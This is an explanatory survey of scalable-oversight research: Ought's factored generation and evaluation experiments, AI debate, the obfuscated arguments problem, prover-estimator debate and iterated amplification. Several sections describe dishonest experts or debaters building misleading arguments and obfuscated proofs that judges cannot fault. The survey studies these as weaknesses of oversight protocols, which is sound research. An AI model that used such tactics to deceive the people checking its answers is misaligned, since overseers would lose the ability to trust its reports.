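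After a few experiments, the team concluded that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task complex enough to be interesting. They could avoid this by using experts as oracles to answer whole branches directly, but then they had to assume that people could have done those branches by splitting them into smaller pieces.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a separate experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the problem before. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total.

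The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving it. One line of code contained a mistake that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to tag their notes so others could tell which parts to skip.

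This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, so many problems got no more time than one person might have needed. Only 25 of the chains had more than five players. The players were also new to this way of working, and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on such problems. The relay also tests the hypothesis only indirectly, since players saw the whole problem and everyone's notes. It does show how much of a short turn a worker can spend catching up.

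### Teaching GPT-2 to split questions

In 2019, Ought tested whether a language model could take over the splitting. It used OpenAI's GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-3, and the Complex Web Questions dataset. One of the questions is what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. To answer it, you have to find out who the actress is and then look up her role. Ought's system split each question, searched Google for the answers to the parts and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

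The second test used numerical estimates, including the question about the frog. Ought found that GPT-2 could learn from human examples only if they followed a strict format: the question, a more formal version of it, the subquestions, and a formula for combining the answers. The model's steps then matched the human ones on 15% of validation questions. Two people can split a question differently and both get a good estimate, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

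Ought also measured how quickly the models improved with more data. On small decomposition tasks, each halving of the model's prediction error took k times as much data, where k was constant. If k is 10, halving the error twice takes 100 times as many examples. Ought calculated k for different ways of writing down the estimates, which helped it settle on the strict format. A team that plans to collect human splits could run the same test on a small batch before paying for a large one.

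Ought called the results weak initial evidence that training general language models to split tasks might be promising. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they show what a 2019 model could do. Splitting these questions also takes little insight because their wording already suggests the parts.

### Whether hard problems can be split

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, attacked the whole approach in an August 2022 post he called a deliberately one-sided rant. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work. A product designer who can't code and an engineer who doesn't know what the designer wants will produce something worse than one person with both skills. A business owner and a lawyer have the same trouble with a contract. Companies have not found a general solution, even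 though they could make a lot of money from one. Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, such as assembly-line production, but a method that relies on splitting everything can fail because of a single subproblem that doesn't split.

An engineer who replied to the post explained why this happens. On the teams he had worked in, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip could disappear once someone realised the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. Someone who sees only the question about the laser won't think of changing the algorithm. A good split therefore depends on knowing which parts of the problem affect one another, and people often learn this only by working on the whole problem. If so, people can't split a hard problem well until somebody understands it, and by then much of the difficult work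 is done.

Wentworth also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that usually the same person would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. Goldhaber and Evans do not report this, and describe one problem on which players quickly built on each other's work. Their experiment fits Wentworth's view, but it was too small and too loosely controlled to show whether he is right.

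Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argue that the copies of the model in iterated amplification do not have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. A company would not normally employ ten people for a 10% gain, but here the extra copies are needed only during training. The copies also have no conflicting interests, and they can work one after another if a task cannot be done in parallel. Finally, human organisations often achieve more than individuals, despite office politics.

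This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but a weaker one to the claim that the pieces may not help at all. If the right answer depends on a connection between two pieces that nobody sees together, combining the partial answers may produce something worse than one copy's first attempt, and the model would learn from that. The comparison with organisations is also imperfect, because employees spend months learning how their work fits in with everyone else's, while each worker in Ought's design has 15 minutes.

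In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out a further difference. A company has to train every employee to follow a complicated protocol for working together, whereas developers could teach it to one model and then copy the model. Wentworth agreed but thought that, if the method depends on this difference, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority. The relay players had no practised protocol, so their results are weak evidence of how well one would work.

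### From doing the task to judging the answer

In March 2019, Ought switched its experiments from factored generation to factored evaluation, a change for which it gave four reasons. Participants now split the work of deciding which of two answers was better, rather than the work of producing an answer.

If people or models can already produce good answers, a team doesn't need to rebuild their abilities out of small pieces. It can use a model trained in the ordinary way, as long as the team can judge the model's answers.

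Judging is often easier than doing. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even one they couldn't have solved.

The third reason was the size of the trees. Ought could keep a tree small by letting experts answer most branches and expanding only the difficult ones. It could find those by rewarding an adversary for pointing out a branch where splitting fails. But having an expert give answers and an adversary look for flaws in them is already close to factored evaluation. After Ought switched to factored evaluation, it soon found that evaluation trees could become very large too.

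The fourth reason is that factored generation produces training examples for a model to copy, but no measure of which departures from them matter. A model that can't copy the examples exactly needs that measure too, which is the weakness of imitation that Stiennon and colleagues described. A verdict that one answer is better than another provides it, in the same form as the comparisons used to train a reward model.

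Factored evaluation also avoids part of Wentworth's objection, because an expert or model that understands the whole problem can write the answer. The person judging it still has to find questions that expose its faults. Stuhlmüller illustrated factored evaluation in a 2019 talk with the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One answer advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another recommends it because it will save money and time over ten years. A layperson can't tell which answer is better, but can check a summary of the factors mentioned in a recent clinical trial by reading the trial. Once they can trust answers to simple questions like this, they can use them to judge answers to slightly harder questions. Ought still expected finished systems to combine generation and evaluation.

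## Checking an answer piece by piece and combining the verdicts

Once people have judged the pieces of an answer, a rule has to combine their verdicts into one verdict on the whole. Ought tested factored evaluation on reading comprehension, using experts who had read a text and judges who had not. This created a gap in knowledge without requiring specialists, and anyone who read the text could check afterwards whether the judges were right.

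### A judge who can read 650 characters

In Ought's 2019 game, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a paragraph, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. The rules stopped both from lying about quotations or their place in the review, so quotations were the only evidence the judge could rely on.

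The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge, under the same limits, decided which of the two answers was honest. That judge could ask further questions, and so on until a judge chose without asking any. If every judge asked all six questions, three rounds of questions would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges.

In an extreme case, a tree grew for more than two months without producing a verdict on the original question. It contained 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agreed to explore one path down the tree and conceded the rest to each other. This keeps the tree small but makes the outcome depend on a single path.

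Ought had hoped players would discover good ways of questioning by trying to win. Players found some tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or on features of music reviews, and Ought wanted methods that would work for open-ended questions generally. One of the more general ideas was to ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, and then follow it. Another was to have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, which judges would check. Ought thought none of the ideas was sufficient alone.

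Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, which could let the malicious expert win. Ought concluded that several people would have to do each piece of work and vote. After some months, it acknowledged that it had not shown that factored evaluation works reliably, and decided that its own staff would design the strategies and test them on very small trees first.

### Arguments about film reviews

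The next experiment, which Ought reported in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, dropped the live questioning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. The tree consisted of subclaims, each with quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

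Each judge saw only one step. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations for and against it. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. For comparison, Ought also showed judges the main claim alone (depth 0) and the main claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full tree was depth 2.

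At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by taking a chosen percentile of the probabilities they gave. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if this figure was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in the tree passed.

The team built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Participants made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. The table shows the results for the settings Ought considered best. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

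| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The published depth-0 and depth-1 columns each add up to 51 trees, although the analysis was supposed to cover 49. The two extra trees make little difference to the percentages, but the columns do not describe exactly the same set.

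Without evidence, judges could not tell which claims were true. They gave both true and false claims a median 50% chance of being true, and when Ought made them choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The depth-2 judges together let through only one of 25 false claims, so the steps they saw contained useful information. They also rejected more than half of the true claims, which Ought accepted because it cared most about keeping false claims out.

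### How much depends on the settings

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The figures in the table therefore show how well the method could be made to fit these trees, and it would probably do worse on new ones. Other settings at depth 2 gave quite different results:

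| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the result in the last row is barely better than that. The best settings used the 1st percentile of the judgments at each step, which is almost the same as the lowest judgment when there are only seven or eight. Ought therefore got its best results by letting one very sceptical judge reject a whole argument, which suggests that a typical judge was too easily persuaded.

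The experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps. The difference between depth 1 and depth 2 is small, and judges of a main claim at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, while all judges at depth 1 could read up to 400. The claims also weren't a fair sample, because the Ought employees who wrote them knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best.

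### Quotations cut from their context

To find out why judges went wrong, Ought looked at individual trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, slightly simplified, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will probably think of teenagers. Ebert meant immature adults in their twenties, and a reader of the full review could tell, because one of the characters is a college graduate, for instance. But the clues were spread over the review, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters of quotation in which to correct the impression. In Ought's notation, if S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text,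 trees like this one had

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who gives the claim a probability above 60% here has reasoned correctly from the evidence, so a more careful judge would make the same mistake.

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, he discussed the film's politics and was excited to see the film spread. No subclaim linked his excitement to the politics, and he was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the missing subclaim because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, which does not discuss the subclaims. Ought proposed letting opponents make claims of their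 own.

Indirect evidence was the most common problem among the twelve rejected true claims. A reviewer may write two paragraphs about scenes that make a film sound good without calling it good, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed substantially in eight of the twelve.

Ought planned to use larger trees, eventually for claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later asked there whether this was Ought's last update on the experiments, because he could find nothing newer. Nobody had replied by September 2025.

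### The arithmetic of combining verdicts

The low recall is partly a consequence of the weakest-link rule. Mistakes accumulate here as they do in factored generation. If a judge accepts each valid step with probability p, independently of the others, a sound argument of n steps survives with probability

$$P(\text{accepted}) = p^n$$

A judge who accepts 90% of valid steps will accept all 20 steps of a sound argument only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In Ought's experiment, trees had 4.2 steps on average and 42% of true claims passed, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 81% per step. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims would pass a 20-step tree. These estimates are rough, since some of the rejected steps really were faulty.

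Having several judges vote on each step helps a great deal if their errors are independent. With five judges, the majority accepts a valid step with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

For p = 0.9 this is 0.991, and all 20 steps of the argument are now judged correctly 84% of the time. This takes 100 judgments, five per step, instead of 20. Longer arguments need only a few more judges per step. With nine judges per step, all the steps of a 200-step argument are also judged correctly 84% of the time, which takes 1,800 judgments.

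A rule for deciding whether a step passes also has to reject bad arguments. The table compares three rules on a flawed but convincing step, like the one about the high-school activists, assuming that 70% of judges accept it.

| Rule for each step | Valid step passes | Sound 20-step argument survives | Convincing flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 12% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 84% | 84% |
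| All five must accept | 59% | 0.003% | 17% |

Voting keeps sound arguments from being rejected but lets more convincing flaws through. Giving every judge a veto catches most of these flaws but rejects almost all long arguments. Ought's best settings were close to a veto, made less strict by a low threshold, and they were workable only because the trees had about four steps. No choice of percentile allows both high precision and long arguments, so a team that wants both has to make the individual steps easier to judge.

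### When judges share a mistake

The 84% for sound arguments also assumes that judges err independently. Suppose instead that half of their errors are shared. One valid step in 20 looks wrong to every judge, perhaps because it uses a word in an unusual sense, and the remaining errors are independent. A single judge still accepts 90% of valid steps, but a majority of five accepts a sound 20-step argument only 35% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise this above 36%, because an argument fails if it contains any of these misleading steps, and the chance that all 20 steps avoid the problem is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

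Ought's data give reasons to expect judges to make the same errors. Judges of the same step read the same few hundred characters, so a misleading quotation could mislead all of them. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average answer was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgments from people who said they were influenced by what they had already seen. A person who misunderstands a review may repeat the misunderstanding at each step, in which case their separate verdicts provide little more information than a single verdict.

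To find such errors, a team has to compare some of the combined verdicts with gold labels. Ought used the verdicts of experts who had read the full review as its gold labels. The team can also try to make the errors less alike, for example by showing different judges different evidence for the same step.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even perfect judges face another problem when an argument is too long to check in full. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments with debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a person judges a small part of the dispute. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

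Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors, so they pick a number X and argue that it has none below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, and the honest debater knows this because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to say which statement is false, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing each range in two, there are over a million ranges after 20 rounds, and at most two of them contain a factor. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

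A judge cannot safely reject every argument whose critic insists it contains a mistake, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one person who considers a flaw very unlikely, another who considers it likely, and spot checks that find no errors. Barnes and Christiano admit that their example is too simple, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments because, as far as they could tell, for every question they could construct a misleading argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

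Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 nodes with less than half the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was 96% against nearly 100%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. An expert may know the answer from long experience with similar problems but have no short argument that a layperson could check.

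Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge has to check 9,500 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 29 random checks are enough for the same chance of finding an error.

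The evidence that such arguments are common comes from one team and one subject. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. She also expected the problem to affect iterated amplification. There, a question can be split into subquestions that the model does not know how to answer, and nobody can tell this from a few branches.

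### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

An early response was to stop splitting during the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives rules under which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. This is impractical for the largest problems.

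In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the splitting but no longer required the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits the claim behind it into a few subclaims. A second model, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

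The prover earns points by exposing the estimator's errors. Each round's score depends on the difference between the probability that the estimator gave a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains points if the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses points if it is in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the implied probability. The estimator loses as many points as the prover gains.

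Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify the false one. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover then has to find a subclaim for which 90% is the wrong estimate and predict the direction of the error, which it cannot do reliably because it can't identify the flaw either. Similarly, a code reviewer faced with one enormous function can be confident that it contains bugs without finding any, and can ask the programmer for tests.

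A dishonest estimator could use the same strategy against a true claim. Even if all ten subclaims are true, it can say that exactly one is false and that nobody knows which. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so the honest prover has little to expose. With more subclaims, the error on each is even smaller.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's split to be stable. Let ε be the largest error in the probability of any subclaim. A split is ρ-stable if such errors can change the conclusion only with limited probability:

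$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small ρ means that the argument tolerates errors. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. For a claim that rests on a clear majority, ρ is much smaller. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, that finding loses its majority only if at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 with 900 studies in the same proportions.

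There are two further assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it uses, and the two models must have similar abilities, so that the prover has no knowledge that it can hide from the estimator. For a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest prover that meets these conditions then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. In the other direction, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps

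$$\text{average payoff} \le \frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one. This upper limit holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so stability is needed only for true answers to win.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a false answer can still win on a particular one. The limit on the estimator's computation grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

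### How far the new rules reach

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the previous paper, gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one.

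In the drug example, a prover lying about the majority must be wrong about at least a quarter of the 60 studies it cites, so a random pick exposes a false one at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions, each ending in one human verdict, would catch the lie 95% of the time. That is many verdicts for one answer, but checking everything in a tree with 90 subclaims per split would take nearly six billion (90⁵).

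These rules work for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules that use human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better. For an argument in which every step has to hold, ρ is the number of steps, and the critic again has to check nearly all of them. Barnes and Christiano were therefore right to be pessimistic about arguments of this kind.

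How useful the results are depends on how many real questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version, reports a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It leaves open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty dataset amount to one piece of evidence, so a majority among them means little.

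Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post, because it stays safe by rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

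There is little experimental evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with one to eight billion parameters on reading comprehension and saw no clear learning. They did not test obfuscated arguments and do not regard the result as a refutation.

All of these proofs also assume that the final human verdict is correct. In a comment on the 2025 summary, a reader asked what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, replied that such systematic bias can make the method unsafe, however well the models debate. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use such methods to judge AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

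## Training a model on the judgments of a person whom the model helps

A large tree of questions is practical only if models answer most of it, and they need labels to learn how. Iterated amplification gets these labels from the tree itself. A person answers a question with the help of several copies of a partly trained model, and the model learns to give the same answer on its own. The person then answers harder questions with the help of copies of the improved model.

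Christiano and colleagues set out the method in 2018. H is the person, X is the model, and Amplify(H, X) is the two working together. H thinks of a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, H thinks of another, and after a few of these H answers the original question, Q. Training then aims for

$$X_{\text{new}}(Q) \approx \text{Amplify}(H, X_{\text{old}})(Q)$$

Amplification produces the answer on the right, and distillation trains X to give the same answer in a single step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification because X learns by imitation rather than from rewards.

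OpenAI gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person can split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways in which the two might interact. These can be split further until a person can answer each question unaided, such as whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The model, X, learns to answer those questions first. At the start its answers are random and don't help the person, H, so the earliest labels are ones H could have given alone. As X improves, H gradually shifts from answering questions to coordinating X's work.

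### Four processes at once

If H had to take part in every training example, the method would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, asking a fixed number of subquestions, k, for each. The system records every step as a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), where Q₁ is the first subquestion, A₁ is X's reply and A is H's final answer.
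2. H′ learns from these transcripts to choose the next subquestion and to turn the replies into a final answer.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without H. The system keeps only the original question and the final answer.
4. X trains on these question-answer pairs.

H′ needs relatively few examples because X answers the subquestions. But H has to keep labelling for as long as X keeps changing. X's replies are nonsense at first and gradually become useful, so H′ keeps receiving kinds of reply that the earlier transcripts do not contain.

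### Five shuffles by hand

One puzzle in the 2018 experiments shows which labels become reliable first. A shuffle, σ, moves five items: 1→3, 2→5, 3→4, 4→1 and 5→2. The task is to find σ⁵(1), the position of item 1 after five shuffles.

X can see the whole shuffle. H can't, but can look up a single move at a time. H halves the number of shuffles, as in the earlier example with 20, and looks up one more move if the total is odd. For five shuffles:

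- H asks X for σ²(1). The answer is 4, because 1→3→4.
- H asks X for σ²(4). The answer is 3, because 4→1→3.
- H looks up σ(3), which is 4.

So σ⁵(1) = σ(σ²(σ²(1))) = 4, and X gets the pair "σ⁵(1), 4" to learn from.

If an untrained X answered that σ²(1) is 2 and that σ²(2) is 5, H would look up σ(5) and record the wrong label, 2. But H can work out σ²(1) without X by looking up σ(1) = 3 and then σ(3) = 4. The first correct labels are therefore those for two and three shuffles, which take only lookups. Once X has learned those, the labels for four to seven shuffles become correct, followed by eight to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63, the largest number in the experiment. H′ and X work on questions of every size throughout, so nobody has to decide when to move on to larger ones.

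The system draws a new random shuffle for each set of questions, so X can't memorise the answers and must learn to follow any shuffle it is given.

### Why the tree is thrown away

After training, X answers a question about 63 shuffles in one step, without subquestions. To label a question during training, H′ splits it once and X answers the parts directly, so the system never builds a whole tree of subquestions. X learned to answer those parts from earlier splits, so it comes to approximate a huge team of copies of H that no one has to assemble.

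Discarding the tree also leaves X free to find a better method. In the example, item 1 returns to its starting place after three shuffles, so five shuffles have the same effect on it as two. H's rule never uses this shortcut, but a model that sees the whole shuffle could learn to. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving an interesting problem in separate parts can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. This partly answers Wentworth's objection that hard problems don't split well, because a clumsy split can still produce a good label, and X doesn't have to split the problem the same way.

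The drawback is that X's answers come without reasons, and there is no record of how X reached them like the one in Ought's workspaces. A user who doubts an answer can split the question again and look at X's answers to the parts, but X may not have reached its original answer by working through those parts.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use multiplication to show how distillation can also fail. A model first learns the easiest cases, such as 9 × 8, and how to split harder ones. For example, 384 × 19 becomes 300 × 19 plus 84 × 19, or 5,700 + 1,596. In principle, the model could work up from there to multiplying large numbers in one step. But a small neural network of a simple kind can't learn to do that even when trained on correct answers, so it won't learn to do it from answers it helped produce. More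 generally, the number of calls in a tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no model can always compress that much work into one call.

The result may still be good enough. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, compresses a vast tree of possible moves into one network that plays very well by human standards, though not perfectly. Evans and colleagues suggest using the fast model where it is reliable and otherwise going back to splitting up the task.

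### The first round is a slow judgment

Ought regarded its study of fast and slow judgments as practice for distillation because the two problems are very similar while amplification is weak. In the first round, the copies of X help a person little, so the label is the person's conclusion after thinking the question through, and X has to predict that conclusion without doing the thinking. In later rounds, X has to predict the verdict of a person with better and better assistants, whose help substitutes for longer and longer deliberation.

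If that is right, a team will face the difficulties of the 2018 study before it amplifies anything. It will have few careful labels, and the study's most accurate methods won't help, because X has to answer questions that nobody has judged. Ought also wanted models that detect when a question is unlike their training questions, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person. This matters more in iterated amplification than in a single round of training, because a confident mistake by the first X goes into the labels used to train the next one.

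### Five puzzles and a hand-written splitter

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known solutions, but did not give the model those solutions. The last column of the table shows how often the system consulted H.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after up to 63 shuffles? | Half the shuffles, then the same number again | 7,000 |
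| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the values of the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
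| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification used no correct answers to the full questions, only H's ways of splitting them into smaller questions and facts that H could look up. The researchers aimed to match the other model's performance, since there is no reason to expect a method that uses less information to do better.

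The method took about twice as much computation per question. To produce one label, the system runs X and H′ between three and ten times each. X then trains on the label about ten times before the system discards it, so producing labels and learning from them take roughly the same amount of computation. The researchers also made training about ten times faster by asking many questions about each puzzle, because X processes the puzzle once and reuses the result for every question. A team with many questions about each long document could do the same.

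In all of these experiments, H was a short program that applied the researchers' fixed rule, not a person. OpenAI explained that real people would have introduced complications and that it planned to use them later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split real tasks and whether a model could learn to imitate the messier splits that people would make. The results also do not show that the method works where nobody can check the final answers, which is the situation it is meant for.

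### Learning without an outside score

The method most similar to iterated amplification is expert iteration, which was used to train AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to look many moves ahead and find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training the network to predict the search's choice makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to Amplify(H, X), and training the network is distillation.

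In a game, the rules decide who won. If the network overrates a position, the search can follow the game from there to a loss, and the loss corrects the network. Iterated amplification has no such outside score. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues give this as the reason a person has to take part.

This is an advantage for tasks that involve value judgments, which X can learn from H's decisions, but it also means that nothing corrects H. Someone who always forgets to ask about maintenance when comparing transit systems will train a model that overlooks maintenance, and more rounds will not reveal the gap. In the puzzles, the looked-up facts kept the answers grounded in fact, but few real questions rest on facts that are so easy to look up.

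### What every round has to achieve

The method depends on H and several copies of X doing better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that a small improvement is enough, but distillation loses part of it. In their experiments, X was always less accurate than the combination it imitated. Suppose the help makes the answers 10% better by some measure, and distillation then loses 4% of their quality. Each round multiplies the quality by 1.10 × 0.96, or about 1.056, and ten rounds improve it by 72%. If distillation loses 10%, the factor is 0.99 and the model slowly gets worse. A team should therefore measure the two effects separately by comparing X alone with X and H together before and after each round of training.

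The training questions also have to include the subquestions. If X is trained only on comparisons of whole transit systems, it won't be able to help when H asks what a tunnel costs. This mattered even in the shuffling puzzle. If Christiano and colleagues had picked the number of shuffles at random between two and 63, more than half of the questions would have involved at least 32 shuffles and only 3% two or three, even though the answers to the rest depend on those. Instead, they divided the questions into five size classes and gave each an equal share. With real tasks, the designers start from the questions they care about and have to work out which others to add.

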